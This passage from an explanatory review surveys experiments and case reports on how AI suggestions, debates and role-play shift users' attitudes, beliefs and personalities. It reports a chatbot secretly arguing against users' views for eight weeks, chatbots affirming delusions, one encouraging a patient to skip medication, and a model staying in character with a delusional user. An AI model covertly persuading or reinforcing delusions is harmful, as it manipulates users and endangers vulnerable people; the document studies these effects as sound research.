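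The comparison with the fixed text is also less controlled than the one between suggestions and a list. A live chatbot could bring up new considerations, which the fixed text did not. People in the chatbot groups also spent about 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, compared with about 9 for the readers, and the extra time for reflection might account for some of the effect.

The advice reused some words from the conversations. The researchers compared each person's advice with the messages from that person's chatbot and with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its content words with the person's own chatbot messages than with the other person's, or about two extra words in a piece of advice with 30 different content words. People rarely copied whole phrases, and they typed every word themselves because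 the editor didn't allow pasting.

An AI's wording can end up in text that a person writes alone. People who picked up more of that wording didn't shift their values detectably further, though they should have if the wording were causing the shift. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't reliably predict their shift either.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged sessions around a topic, but most of what people ask a chatbot in everyday use has nothing to do with policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a preregistered experiment under more natural conditions. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an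 ordinary chatbot. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, which the researchers equate to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points.

The result for covert argument is an average over everyone who had the altered chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. If only one user in 20 raised it, and the chatbot's arguments moved each of those users by 20 points, the average shift would be 1 point. The experiment is therefore a good guide to how a slanted chatbot affects a population that mostly uses it for other things, but a much weaker guide to how it affects a person who talks about the policy every day.

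Timing could also explain some of the difference. People might have met a covert argument in the second week and forgotten it by the eighth, while the open conversation came at the end. Open persuasion fades too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI conversations moved people by 12.9 percentage points immediately, but by only 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. The issues and participants were different, so the 1.9 points aren't closely comparable with the 1 point from covert argument. But an immediate shift of 21 points is probably a poor guide to how people will vote months later.

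Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a conversation about politics. This seems right for most users. Mara is an exception, because she chose a story about refugees and the subject comes up in nearly every scene. Over three weeks, a slanted chatbot would have many chances to influence her views on it.

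### Writing as oneself and writing as Oskar

The shifts in these experiments are hard to rank because the participants did different tasks and the researchers used different comparison groups.

| Experiment | What people were doing | What the AI supplied | Comparison group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Giving their own opinion | Slanted sentences | Wrote alone | About 0.2 SD in attitude |
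| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Giving their own opinion | Slanted sentences | Wrote alone | Nearly half a point out of 5 in attitude |
| Rahman and colleagues | Advising a stranger | Considerations, with no side to promote | Read a fixed AI text | 0.37 to 0.51 SD in value priorities, gone by the next task |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Using a chatbot as usual | Hidden arguments when the topic came up | Used an ordinary chatbot | 0.034 SD in attitude |
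| Velez and colleagues, open | Having one persuasive conversation | Open arguments | Used an ordinary chatbot | 0.36 SD in attitude |

None of the participants in the table's studies were playing a character. The essay writers were trying to say what they thought, and the people responding to dilemmas were trying to give good advice. When they accepted an AI's sentence or idea, they presumably did so because it seemed true, or at least sensible.

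Mara uses a different test. When the chatbot suggests a line for Oskar about foreigners bringing disease, she asks whether he would say it, and she may keep it because it is harsh. This could protect her by giving her a distance from the words that the essay writers did not have from theirs.

It could also leave her more exposed to dubious claims. A writer giving her own opinion on refugees would probably notice and reject a dubious claim about disease. Mara has no reason to check it, because Oskar is allowed to be wrong, so she may later mistake the claim for her own without ever having considered whether it was true.

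The people who accepted no suggestions raise a further worry, because Mara reads far more of the chatbot's text than she uses. She reads the lines she rejects for Oskar and everything the doctor, the captain and the council say. If reading slanted suggestions is enough to shift an opinion, writing all of Oskar's speeches herself would not protect her from the chatbot's slant.

To find out whether the role protects or exposes her, a researcher would have to give the same slanted suggestions to people writing as themselves and to people writing as a character such as Oskar. Each condition would also need a comparison group that got no suggestions. If the suggestions changed the attitudes of people writing as Oskar less than those of people writing as themselves, the fiction would be giving them some protection.

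## What have experiments on role-play and fiction with AI found?

People's attitudes shift when they argue or write stories with an AI, but no experiment so far has shown that speaking for someone else causes the shift. In the strongest studies, the AI's arguments or the events of the story could explain the shift just as well.

### Playing devil's advocate against an AI

Most of the evidence on arguing comes from the debating experiment with 527 Americans in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told participants that it was a "role-playing game". Participants had to imagine a party where an outspoken acquaintance was talking about politics, and then take the opposite side. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the acquaintance's lines, starting with a provocative remark about voting by mail,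 health policy, unions or oil and gas drilling. The conversation usually lasted about 15 minutes.

The researchers randomly decided whether the acquaintance shared the participant's real opinion, which forced the participant to play devil's advocate. Two weeks later, they invited everyone back to do the same task on a new issue.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than those who played devil's advocate, by 0.20 standard deviations (plausible range about 0.03 to 0.37). This result is tentative because the preregistration treated the change of opinion as exploratory. The main preregistered outcome was how much people preferred those who shared their opinion over those who didn't, and this preference also shrank more among the defenders.

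Another 58 people wrote an essay alone, either for or against their own view. People who defended their view against the AI moved 0.43 SD further towards the other side than those who defended theirs in an essay. People who argued against their own view moved no further with an AI partner than without one. This is what one would expect if the AI's arguments caused most of the change, since only the people defending their view against the AI read a case against it.

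The published differences also imply that, among people writing alone, devil's advocates softened their preference for their own side about 0.20 SD more than defenders did. Defenders softened 0.33 SD more with the AI than alone, devil's advocates softened about 0.08 SD less with it, and defenders who faced the AI softened 0.21 SD more than devil's advocates who did (0.33 + 0.08 − 0.21 = 0.20). With about 29 people in each group, the true figure could be between roughly −0.3 and 0.7. But the direction is what the older research would predict, and the estimate is close to the 0.26 SD that students shifted in the large experiment on tuition fees. Arguing against one's own opinion may still change attitudes much as it did in the 1950s, until a partner starts arguing for that opinion.

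Devil's advocates who had argued against the AI also said they understood the other side less well than did those who had written alone (d = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suspect that people were discouraged from reconsidering their true opinion by seeing a knowledgeable chatbot support it.

The chatbot's tone also made a difference. In half of the conditions, GPT-5.1 tried to win the argument, and in the other half it looked for common ground and asked participants what it was missing. Participants playing devil's advocate softened more towards the other side in the friendlier version (d = 0.26). The researchers had predicted this and attributed it to emotional safety. A simpler possible explanation is that a chatbot that admits to gaps in its case argues less strongly for what participants already believe, so it does less to stop their views from softening.

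For people defending their own view, tone made no detectable difference. Compared with beforehand, they softened by 0.34 SD in the hostile debates and 0.27 SD in the friendlier discussions. This counts somewhat against the idea that tournament debaters ignore their opponents because they are trying to win. However, a paid survey participant arguing with a chatbot probably cares much less about winning than a debater at the Rotterdam tournament.

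Whether these findings apply to Mara depends on which characters the chatbot gives good arguments. If she speaks for Oskar while the doctor argues well for the refugees, she hears her own opinion defended, as the devil's advocates did. If the council agrees with Oskar and keeps supplying him with reasons, her speeches and the chatbot's arguments both support his view. Zhu and colleagues didn't test that combination, because their chatbot always opposed the position the participant had to argue. This arrangement is fairly common in fiction, where a character usually has allies, and it seems the most likely to change someone's mind.

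### A possible delayed effect

People who played devil's advocate may have become slightly more inclined to see things from other people's point of view between the two sessions. Their self-reported scores on a standard questionnaire rose by about 0.6 points (0.17 SD) over that interval, but did not rise during either session. People who defended their own view gained a little during the first session and nothing afterwards.

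The researchers connect this with the sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence as people forget what made them discount it. In their account, the chatbot's eloquent support for participants' real opinions gave them a reason to dismiss the opposing case. Two weeks later, participants had forgotten much of what the chatbot wrote but still remembered the arguments they had come up with themselves.

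If that is right, measuring Mara's attitude ten minutes after the last scene could miss most of Oskar's influence, and her vote a month later would show more of it. But the result is fragile. The researchers found it in an analysis they hadn't planned, and they made many comparisons without adjusting for the number. A third of the participants missed the second session, leaving only ten essay writers for comparison. Across the whole study, neither group's scores rose enough to rule out chance. The questionnaire also measures a general habit of considering other people's viewpoints, which someone could strengthen without changing their mind about any policy.

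The other changes mostly looked short-lived or narrow. Defending their view on one issue did not soften people's opinions on the three issues they had not discussed. By the start of the second session, people's preference for their own side had returned, but the questions were now about supporters and opponents of a different policy. So the experiment can't show whether someone who warmed to opponents of postal voting still felt warmer towards them two weeks later.

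About 17% of the people told to argue against their own view didn't do it. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, because dropping them would have left a group unusually comfortable with arguing against their own views. Keeping them in probably made the effect of the assignment look weaker than it was. But an analysis of only the people who followed the instructions showed a similar pattern, so non-compliance is unlikely to explain why the prediction failed.

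### When the AI only asks questions

If the AI's arguments overwhelm the user's own, one remedy is for the AI to make none. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared this approach with ordinary persuasion. They ran one experiment with 1,862 Americans on immigration and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. In both, they used the language model GPT-4 to try to move people away from their initial opinions.

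Some participants read a single persuasive message, either a general one or one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and politics. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly for the other side. A fourth group had a motivational interview of the same length. Motivational interviewing is a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions and reflects the answers back, so that people find their own reasons to change. In these interviews, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to help people convince themselves without introducing new arguments. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

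The interview was often the weakest approach, although the researchers had expected it to work best. The other three approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on both topics and differed little from one another. The interview had a detectable effect on opinions about schools but not about immigration, the topic closest to Mara's. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two percentage points, so they would have detected a big advantage for self-persuasion.

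GPT-4 seems to have followed its instructions. When the researchers mapped everything it wrote by meaning, the persuasive messages formed separate liberal and conservative clusters, while the interviews looked much the same whichever way GPT-4 was trying to move people. The interview was therefore a fairly clean test of whether people can persuade themselves when an AI prompts them but doesn't give them arguments.

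But the test was short, and people may need more than six turns to find a good reason for a policy they dislike. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that self-generated arguments lose their advantage when they are hard to think of. The interview also let people keep defending what they believed, whereas a devil's advocate has to argue for the other side. Mara has a stronger reason to keep looking for arguments than an interviewee or a devil's advocate does, because the scene stops if Oskar has nothing to say.

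These results fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuaded people more when told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. When an AI tries to change someone's opinion in a few minutes, good material from the AI appears to matter more than getting the person to take part. Argyle and colleagues measured attitudes only immediately afterwards, so they could not have detected a delayed effect like the one that may have appeared among the devil's advocates.

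### Writing a story about one's own life

An AI can use fiction to influence people without arguing. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the As-If Machine, which co-writes stories with people about their own lives and never mentions which policy they should support. It uses four agents, which are separate calls to a language model with different instructions.

A hypothetical participant might be a bus driver who lives with her elderly father. She first fills in a form about her circumstances, and the system turns her answers into a short profile.

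1. The Initializer writes an opening in which the event reaches her. In one experiment the event is a cyberattack on satellites, so the opening might have her ticket machine fail on the first run of the morning.
2. The Predictor works out what else would follow for someone in her position. Card payments might stop, and she might be unable to phone her father.
3. The Storyteller joins the opening and the consequences into a plot of about a hundred words, which she doesn't see.
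4. She continues the story from the opening. When she pauses, the Autocompleter draws on her profile, the plot and her text so far to suggest the next few words.

Before she types anything, the AI has already determined what kind of thing will happen. Even if she rejects every suggestion, she is still writing about a world in which the attack has disrupted her morning. A chatbot that generates the setting of a role-play has the same kind of influence.

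The science funding experiment came first and had 1,007 participants. Co-writing made the cuts feel much less distant but barely changed attitudes. The second experiment, on satellite cybersecurity, had 894 participants. As in the first, one comparison group read a scenario and the other co-wrote about something unrelated. The scenario came from a NATO workshop and described a day without satellites.

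This time attitudes changed substantially. People who co-wrote the satellite story were 0.54 SD more supportive of satellite cybersecurity than the readers and 0.67 SD more supportive than a third group, who wrote about something unrelated. When asked on a 100-point scale whether they would vote against a candidate who wanted to cut its funding, the co-writers averaged 72, the readers 62 and the third group 58.

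The difference between the topics may come from how settled people's views were. Before the task, participants rated their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 7. The table shows how much more supportive the co-writers were than each comparison group, in standard deviations. "Low" familiarity means a rating of 1 or 2.

| Familiarity with the topic | Science funding, compared with readers | Science funding, compared with unrelated writing | Satellites, compared with readers | Satellites, compared with unrelated writing |
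|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Low | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Higher | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

On science funding, all of the effect came from people who knew little about the subject. On satellite security, people who knew more still shifted by about half a standard deviation, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. But few people have firm opinions about satellite security, even if they have heard of it. The researchers found that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and that people's politics better predicted their attitudes to science funding.

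The two experiments also used different kinds of questions. The science attitude score combined the share of federal spending people would give to medical research with how much they thought American science had benefited them over the past decade. A story about a future shortage of specialists has little bearing on that second question. The satellite questions were directly about importance, spending and voting. The researchers checked several other explanations and still favour the one about settled views, but a better set of questions might have revealed a larger effect on attitudes to science funding.

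The co-writers' small advantage over the readers in that experiment is also hard to interpret because the story the readers saw seems to have persuaded nobody. In it, a new therapy cures a girl's cancer. It was designed to increase support for science, but its readers finished slightly less supportive than people who had written about something unrelated.

Some participants thought the focus on their own lives had distracted them from the policy. One wrote that the story had made them think about funding "in my own life" more than about science funding overall. A 14-month wait for a specialist made the cuts vivid for some people but seemed absurd to others, and a few found the satellite attack too apocalyptic to believe.

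### Accepted words and supplied feelings

Participants accepted 4,068 of the 23,496 suggestions, or about one in six. Those who accepted more of the AI's text did not change their attitudes more. This fits the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which writers who accepted none of an assistant's suggestions still changed their attitudes. This result doesn't rule out an effect of the AI's words, because participants chose how many to accept and all of them had read the AI's opening. But the number of accepted words would be a poor measure of how much a story had influenced someone.

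Feeling in control of the story didn't seem to protect people either. Participants who felt most in control ended up with much the same attitudes as those who felt least in control. People who disliked AI were affected about as much as people who liked it.

In early tests, when a user typed "I was", the AI would complete the sentence with an emotion the user didn't have. Testers objected often enough that the researchers barred the system from suggesting feelings.

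Mara might not object in the same way. If the chatbot writes that Oskar is disgusted by the crowd on the quay, the disgust is Oskar's and doesn't obviously contradict anything Mara feels herself. Nobody has tested whether supplying a character's emotions makes the story more influential, because every version of the As-If Machine in the experiments followed the rule.

These experiments show only a limited amount about role enactment because the participants wrote as themselves throughout. They did not have to speak for anyone they disagreed with, and the system was designed to make the events feel as though they were happening to them. The effect on attitudes was more closely associated with how relevant the issue felt to participants' own lives than with how absorbed they were in the story. If personal relevance drives the effect, writing as someone with a very different life, such as a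 harbourmaster in another century, could change attitudes much less. However, the researchers measured relevance and attitudes at the same time, so either could have influenced the other.

It is also unclear which part of the system changed participants' attitudes, because Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test the personalised opening, the hidden plot and the co-writing separately. Participants might have changed their minds just as much after reading a finished story about, say, their own bus route. The researchers asked about attitudes only immediately after the co-writing.

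### Spending a day as a caregiver or a police officer

In *A Day in Their Shoes*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what sociologists call "dirty work", meaning jobs that people look down on because they are unpleasant, dangerous or servile. One hundred young adults in China each spent a simulated day as a janitor, caregiver, police officer or firefighter in a text story that GPT-4o generated as they played.

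The model described a situation and offered a few possible responses. Players chose one or typed their own, and the model continued the story accordingly. In one caregiver's day, a hungry toddler cries during breakfast, the employer cancels lunch without warning and then asks for extra work in the evening, and the caregiver's own family complains when she gets home late. Four experienced workers from each job had tried the stories first and rated them fairly realistic, with averages between 5.3 and 6.3 out of 7. A police officer pointed out that officers like him don't issue parking fines in China, and the researchers corrected the instructions.

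Players said afterwards that they knew much more about the job. The researchers treat this as a reduction in stigma, but most of the questions were about how familiar people were with the job's duties, skills and stresses. Only two questions, on how much the profession contributes to society and how badly society would manage without it, came close to measuring an attitude.

| Job played | Knowledge of the job before (1 to 7) | Knowledge after | Perceived value of the job before (1 to 7) | Perceived value after |
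|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 2.69 | 4.36 | 2.36 | 3.86 |
| Caregiver | 2.21 | 3.73 | 2.80 | 3.76 |
| Firefighter | 2.56 | 4.19 | 4.20 | 4.78 |
| Police officer | 3.05 | 4.37 | 5.00 | 5.24 |

The perceived value of janitors and caregivers rose clearly. The rises for firefighters and police officers were smaller, perhaps because people already respected those jobs, and could be due to chance. Players also reported fairly high empathy with the workers and felt close to them, but the researchers measured both only after the story, so they can't tell whether either had increased.

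The bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group that didn't play. The researchers assigned people to jobs at random, but they didn't have anyone do something else or read a finished story about the same day instead. Some of the increase could have come from answering the same questions twice or from learning what a caregiver does.

Demand effects are also a serious possibility. The instructions for the police story told GPT-4o to end with a message expressing hope that the experience had "fostered greater empathy for the profession". Players then filled in a questionnaire about their empathy, and the message would have made it harder to report feeling none.

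The researchers could have added a useful comparison with little extra work by having every player rate all four jobs before and after playing. For example, the ratings of caregivers by people who played janitors could then have served as a control for the ratings by people who played caregivers. A 1.5-point rise in how highly people who played janitors valued that job would be stronger evidence that the role changed their attitudes if people who played firefighters hadn't also started to value janitors more.

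Several of the fifteen players interviewed described a change that went beyond learning facts. One had heard parents use street sweeping to frighten children into studying, and said that playing a janitor had shown how hurtful this was. But another, who had played a firefighter, thought the story might strengthen stereotypes by dwelling on danger. People could come away more sympathetic to firefighters but less interested in becoming one. A single "stigma" score would not separate this change in attitude towards the workers from the change in attitude towards the job.

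The players seem to have drawn heavily on their own views and priorities. One who played a police officer chose to celebrate a child's birthday instead of reporting for duty, and remarked that a real officer might have had no choice. A player in the caregiver role responded to a request to work late by asking about overtime pay. They were working out what they would do in the worker's position, which is perspective-taking rather than becoming the character. The roles also didn't come with opinions that the players rejected, so they could sympathise with a tired caregiver without giving up any of their beliefs.

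### Testing the explanations of self-persuasion

These experiments only weakly test the explanations for why speaking for a view might change someone's mind. The clearest match is that people unfamiliar with the topic shifted more in the As-If Machine experiments, since every explanation except dissonance predicts a larger shift in people who haven't made up their minds. But ordinary learning would also predict this, because someone who has never thought about satellites has more to learn from a story about them, whether she writes it or reads it.

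The debating experiment provides another test of why people soften, because Zhu and colleagues had the chatbot offer some participants an extra £1 for changing its mind or exposing its blind spots. According to dissonance theory, the money should have given devil's advocates an excuse for arguing against their own views and made them soften less, as the $20 did in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. If people change because they search for good arguments, the money should have made them try harder and soften more.

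The bonus had no detectable effect on how participants felt about the two sides. Devil's advocates who could earn it reported understanding the other side better in the moment (d = 0.28), which slightly favours the idea that they searched for reasons. But everyone was already earning about £18 an hour, so another pound was not much of an excuse or an incentive.

None of the experiments tested the remaining predictions. No one compared people who chose a role with people who were assigned one, or the same role in fiction and in a straightforward debate. Zhu and colleagues point out that they also lacked a group arguing with a human. Without one, we can't tell whether the devil's advocates failed to soften because their partner was a machine or because any capable opponent would have had the same effect.

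### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to play a character whose values oppose their own in a role-play with an AI, and then compared their attitudes with a control group's, though a limited search could have missed one. So probably no one has directly tested Mara's question of whether speaking for Oskar changes her view of refugees.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment with random assignment and a second survey at least a month later. The experiment varied whether a chatbot agreed or disagreed with people in the way they would expect from their own political side or the other one. The users spoke as themselves rather than playing a role.

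The case closest to Mara's comes from an art exhibition. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) describes a role-playing game in which visitors created stories with one of five language models and then talked about the experience. One visitor was deeply shocked to realise that she had slipped into a fascist role without noticing. When she played again with a different model, the story went quite differently.

Her reaction shows how a series of small choices can lead a player into a role she finds repugnant, and that the model may influence where the story leads. It gives no sign that she became more sympathetic to fascism, and she seems to have recoiled from it once she recognised it, as Mara might if she reread Oskar's forty speeches. But the exhibition could not identify visitors who slipped into such a role without ever noticing.

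## What do accounts of long-running AI role-play show?

Some people who role-play with chatbots say it has changed their personality, blurred their memories or altered what they expect from other people. They say much less about whether they came to share a character's political or moral views. The evidence consists of forum posts, chat logs and case reports, which can't show how common such changes are and rarely show that role-play caused them.

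### What people choose to play

Mara's wartime port would be an unusual choice on Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 descriptions of user-made characters from the platform and analysed 2,468 of them in detail, along with 2,078 Reddit posts.

| What the description set up | 1,468 most popular characters | 1,000 random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
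| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| A character from existing fiction or fandom | 39% | 57% |

When power was unequal, the chatbot's character usually had more. In one popular scenario, the character is a pop star who runs a company and the user is his assistant. Violence also came more often from the character than from the user. Most of the popular characters offer the user a romance, sometimes as the weaker partner, rather than a policy to defend. If such roles change attitudes, they are most likely to change attitudes toward jealousy, control and violence between partners, which the researchers did not measure.

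A description also shows only how the creator wants the character to behave, and the character may act differently in conversation. One Reddit user complained that a character proposed marriage after a single compliment, and others said that chatbots had made family scenes flirtatious. The most popular characters had typically each exchanged about 29 million messages with users, but the researchers didn't study those conversations.

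Many descriptions also give the user a part, such as a prisoner, a schoolchild or someone in debt to the mafia. People choose these roles, but a stranger has written the opening. Mara invented Oskar herself, which makes her more like the Reddit users who build stories on the platform. Some of them said doing so helped with writer's block, and one enjoyed no longer having to come up with every idea. A young user in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* described a plot that ended up three books long.

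### Personas that carry over

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. A few of the quotations describe a persona affecting the person who plays it. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the writers' privacy. One user noticed that the characters they often played were affecting how they behaved and saw themselves. Another felt their personality outside the app becoming more like the persona they used in it. A third said they were becoming more like their characters than they wanted.

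The paper does not report how many users felt changed by a persona. It assigns 664 posts to a theme about role-play and identity, but that theme also covers complaints about role-play quality, serious emotional attachment and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions linked to chatbots. The number of users who felt changed could therefore be far smaller.

These three accounts concern personality and behaviour rather than attitudes. Mara could become as blunt as Oskar and still want to admit refugees. Kaufman and Libby's readers also saw their own personalities differently, rating themselves as more introverted after reading about an introvert, perhaps because the story was still on their minds. That explanation fits less well for a teenager who notices the change after stepping back, though somebody who plays every evening is never away from the story for long.

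Another user sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. If Mara had the same trouble, she might later mistake one of Oskar's arguments for her own. But the user was unsure about events, and the paper does not report anyone confusing a character's opinions with their own.

The posts about morality are mostly about using chatbots at all. One user felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be, but they were still judging themselves by their old values, so the post is poor evidence that their values had changed. Another knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. A character can evidently affect a user's feelings even when the user knows it is artificial.

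The clearest sign of a changed attitude is in how users view other people. One user said that their chatbot provided most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. A Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study expected never to find a partner as perfect as their chatbot. Both seem to have begun to see real relationships less favourably, probably because of how the character treated them, since neither had argued for that view while playing a role.

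Other users welcomed the effects. One practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then told a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns and concluded that their assigned gender didn't fit. Some found it easier to describe panic or painful experiences through a scene than to talk about them directly. A Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study replayed situations that had set off mental health episodes, and credited this with helping their recovery. These accounts are no stronger evidence than the worrying ones, because both depend on people's own explanations of why they changed.

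### Distorted beliefs and borrowed judgements

Unlike forum posts, a company's chat logs include the conversations of people who would never post. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces her that the forest is scrubland, it has distorted her beliefs. If she knows what the forest is but the chatbot pressures her into putting the economy first, against her own values, it has distorted her value judgement. If she lets the chatbot write a public comment that doesn't reflect her view, it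 has distorted her action.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none.

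The last result is weak evidence that chatbots don't change people's values. The method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. If Mara's values shifted over three weeks, she might not notice, and she would have little reason to tell the chatbot if she did. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so if she opened a new one every evening, they would have seen 21 unconnected scenes.

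Most of the potential distortion of value judgements occurred outside role-play, when users asked whether a partner was manipulative, or whether they themselves had behaved badly, and accepted the chatbot's verdict. Role-play did appear in another category, which covers people who treat the AI as an authority. Some of the users who called Claude "Master" did so in creative role-play. Someone playing a servant may not be deferring to the AI, so a count of such messages could overstate the AI's influence.

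In some cases of distorted action, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that their values had not changed even though their behaviour had, so studies need to measure the two separately.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average, so user satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

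### When fiction and delusion mix

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in response to contrary evidence. It is different from an ordinary change of attitude, even a large one. If Mara's support for admitting refugees falls from 70 to 62 after she plays Oskar, she isn't deluded. A person can also develop a delusion, such as the belief that a chatbot is divine, and may still have the same political views as before.

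Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use they or their relatives considered harmful (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). About six of the 19 case summaries involve fiction or role-play. One user discussed science fiction with a chatbot and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers. Another wrote stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually came to see it as a mystical being from the texts. A third spent a long time writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings for it.

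Only the first of these three came to see themselves as a character. The other two changed what they believed or felt about the chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health harm. The researchers judged that 102 involved delusions, most commonly that the AI was conscious (47 cases). If Mara's story went wrong in this way, she would probably be more likely to believe that the ship's doctor was a real mind than to adopt Oskar's view of the ships.

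Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that three features of chatbots may combine to amplify delusions: mirroring the user's language, generating content tailored to that user, and agreeing without checking claims against reality. The proposal still needs testing. But a player wants all three from a role-playing partner, who is supposed to match the tone, build a world around the player's character and accept the premise. The same behaviour becomes dangerous when the user stops treating the premise as fiction.

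It can be hard to tell from the text whether someone is role-playing or sincere. Moore and colleagues revised the instructions for their AI classifier many times to help it separate the two. They also checked by hand all 133 messages it had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and found that only 82 did.

Chatbots can mistake a sincere statement for part of a role-play. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users, includes a conversation in which the user says she wants to travel the world telling people to let their AI choose a name and to honour its autonomy. In its reasoning, the model described the exchange as an established fictional romance. It stayed in character and replied that this was the mission it was "born for".

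Unlike Mara, who knows that she is writing a story, some users never think of their exchange with a chatbot as fiction. Over three weeks in May 2025, a chatbot encouraged Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter, to believe that he had made a momentous discovery, and told him to warn people urgently. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) interprets the exchange as the plot of a techno-thriller with Brooks as its hero. Brooks likened the chatbot to the AI assistant in the *Iron Man* films and named it Lawrence.

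### Which came first?

Cause and effect are easy to confuse in clinical cases. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After his diagnosis, he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. Noah agreed with him that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication. The chatbot probably made his treatment less effective, but his psychosis had started before those evenings. The report doesn't describe any fictional game.

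Other cases also involve a clear earlier cause or vulnerability. Shah and Morrin (*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, 2026) describe a man in his thirties whose manic psychosis they attribute to substance use. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a press report about a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who became infatuated with a chatbot persona called Juliette and believed that the company behind the chatbot had killed her.

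A chatbot that encourages a delusion may not make it worse than a different reply would have. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Radio and television have long shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

The same problem affects the finding that teenagers grew more like their personas. A shy teenager might play a bold character because they are already becoming bolder or want to be. They would then grow more like the character even if playing it had no effect. Teenagers also change a good deal in a year whether or not they use a chatbot.

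The posts are a poor guide to how often this happens. If one in 10,000 of Character.AI's 20 million users felt changed by a persona, that would be 2,000 people, enough to produce many sincere posts about a very rare effect. The true rate could also be higher than the posts suggest, because people who changed without noticing would not post about it.

Namvarpour and colleagues also used a keyword filter that gave extra weight to posts combining attachment with distress, and they told the AI model that extracted quotations to prioritise dependence, loneliness and other problems. Their collection therefore can't show whether benefits or harms are more common. An AI model inferred the writers' ages from clues such as exams and parental rules, and nobody verified them, so some of the "teenagers" may be adults.

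### Months of play

These accounts cover long-term use, which experiments have barely studied. Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments wrote for about six minutes, and Zhu and colleagues' debates lasted about 15. Eleven of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study supplied dated logs, which span between 346 and 1,006 days. The most prolific exchanged 121,415 messages, including the chatbot's, over 583 days, or about 200 a day, compared with Mara's forty speeches in three weeks.

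Nobody knows how that much repetition affects a player's attitudes. A small shift could grow with each session, or stop growing once the player has heard all the character's arguments. The factory foremen in Lieberman's study tended to keep their new opinions as long as they kept the job, but a job changes far more of someone's life than a story does.

Long use also gives people time to become attached. In Moore and colleagues' logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it. A player who loves a character will probably spend more time with it and care more about what it seems to think. That could strengthen any "saying is believing" effect, which may depend on how much the speaker values the listener's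 opinion.

Finally, these users chose their roles. An experiment that assigns Oskar at random measures the average effect of playing him, including on people who would never have picked him. Someone who invents a stern harbourmaster and returns to him every night may already find him appealing in some way. Elbing (1967) found that people became more extreme after playing roles that matched their own attitudes, so Mara might become more like Oskar mainly in the ways she already resembled him.

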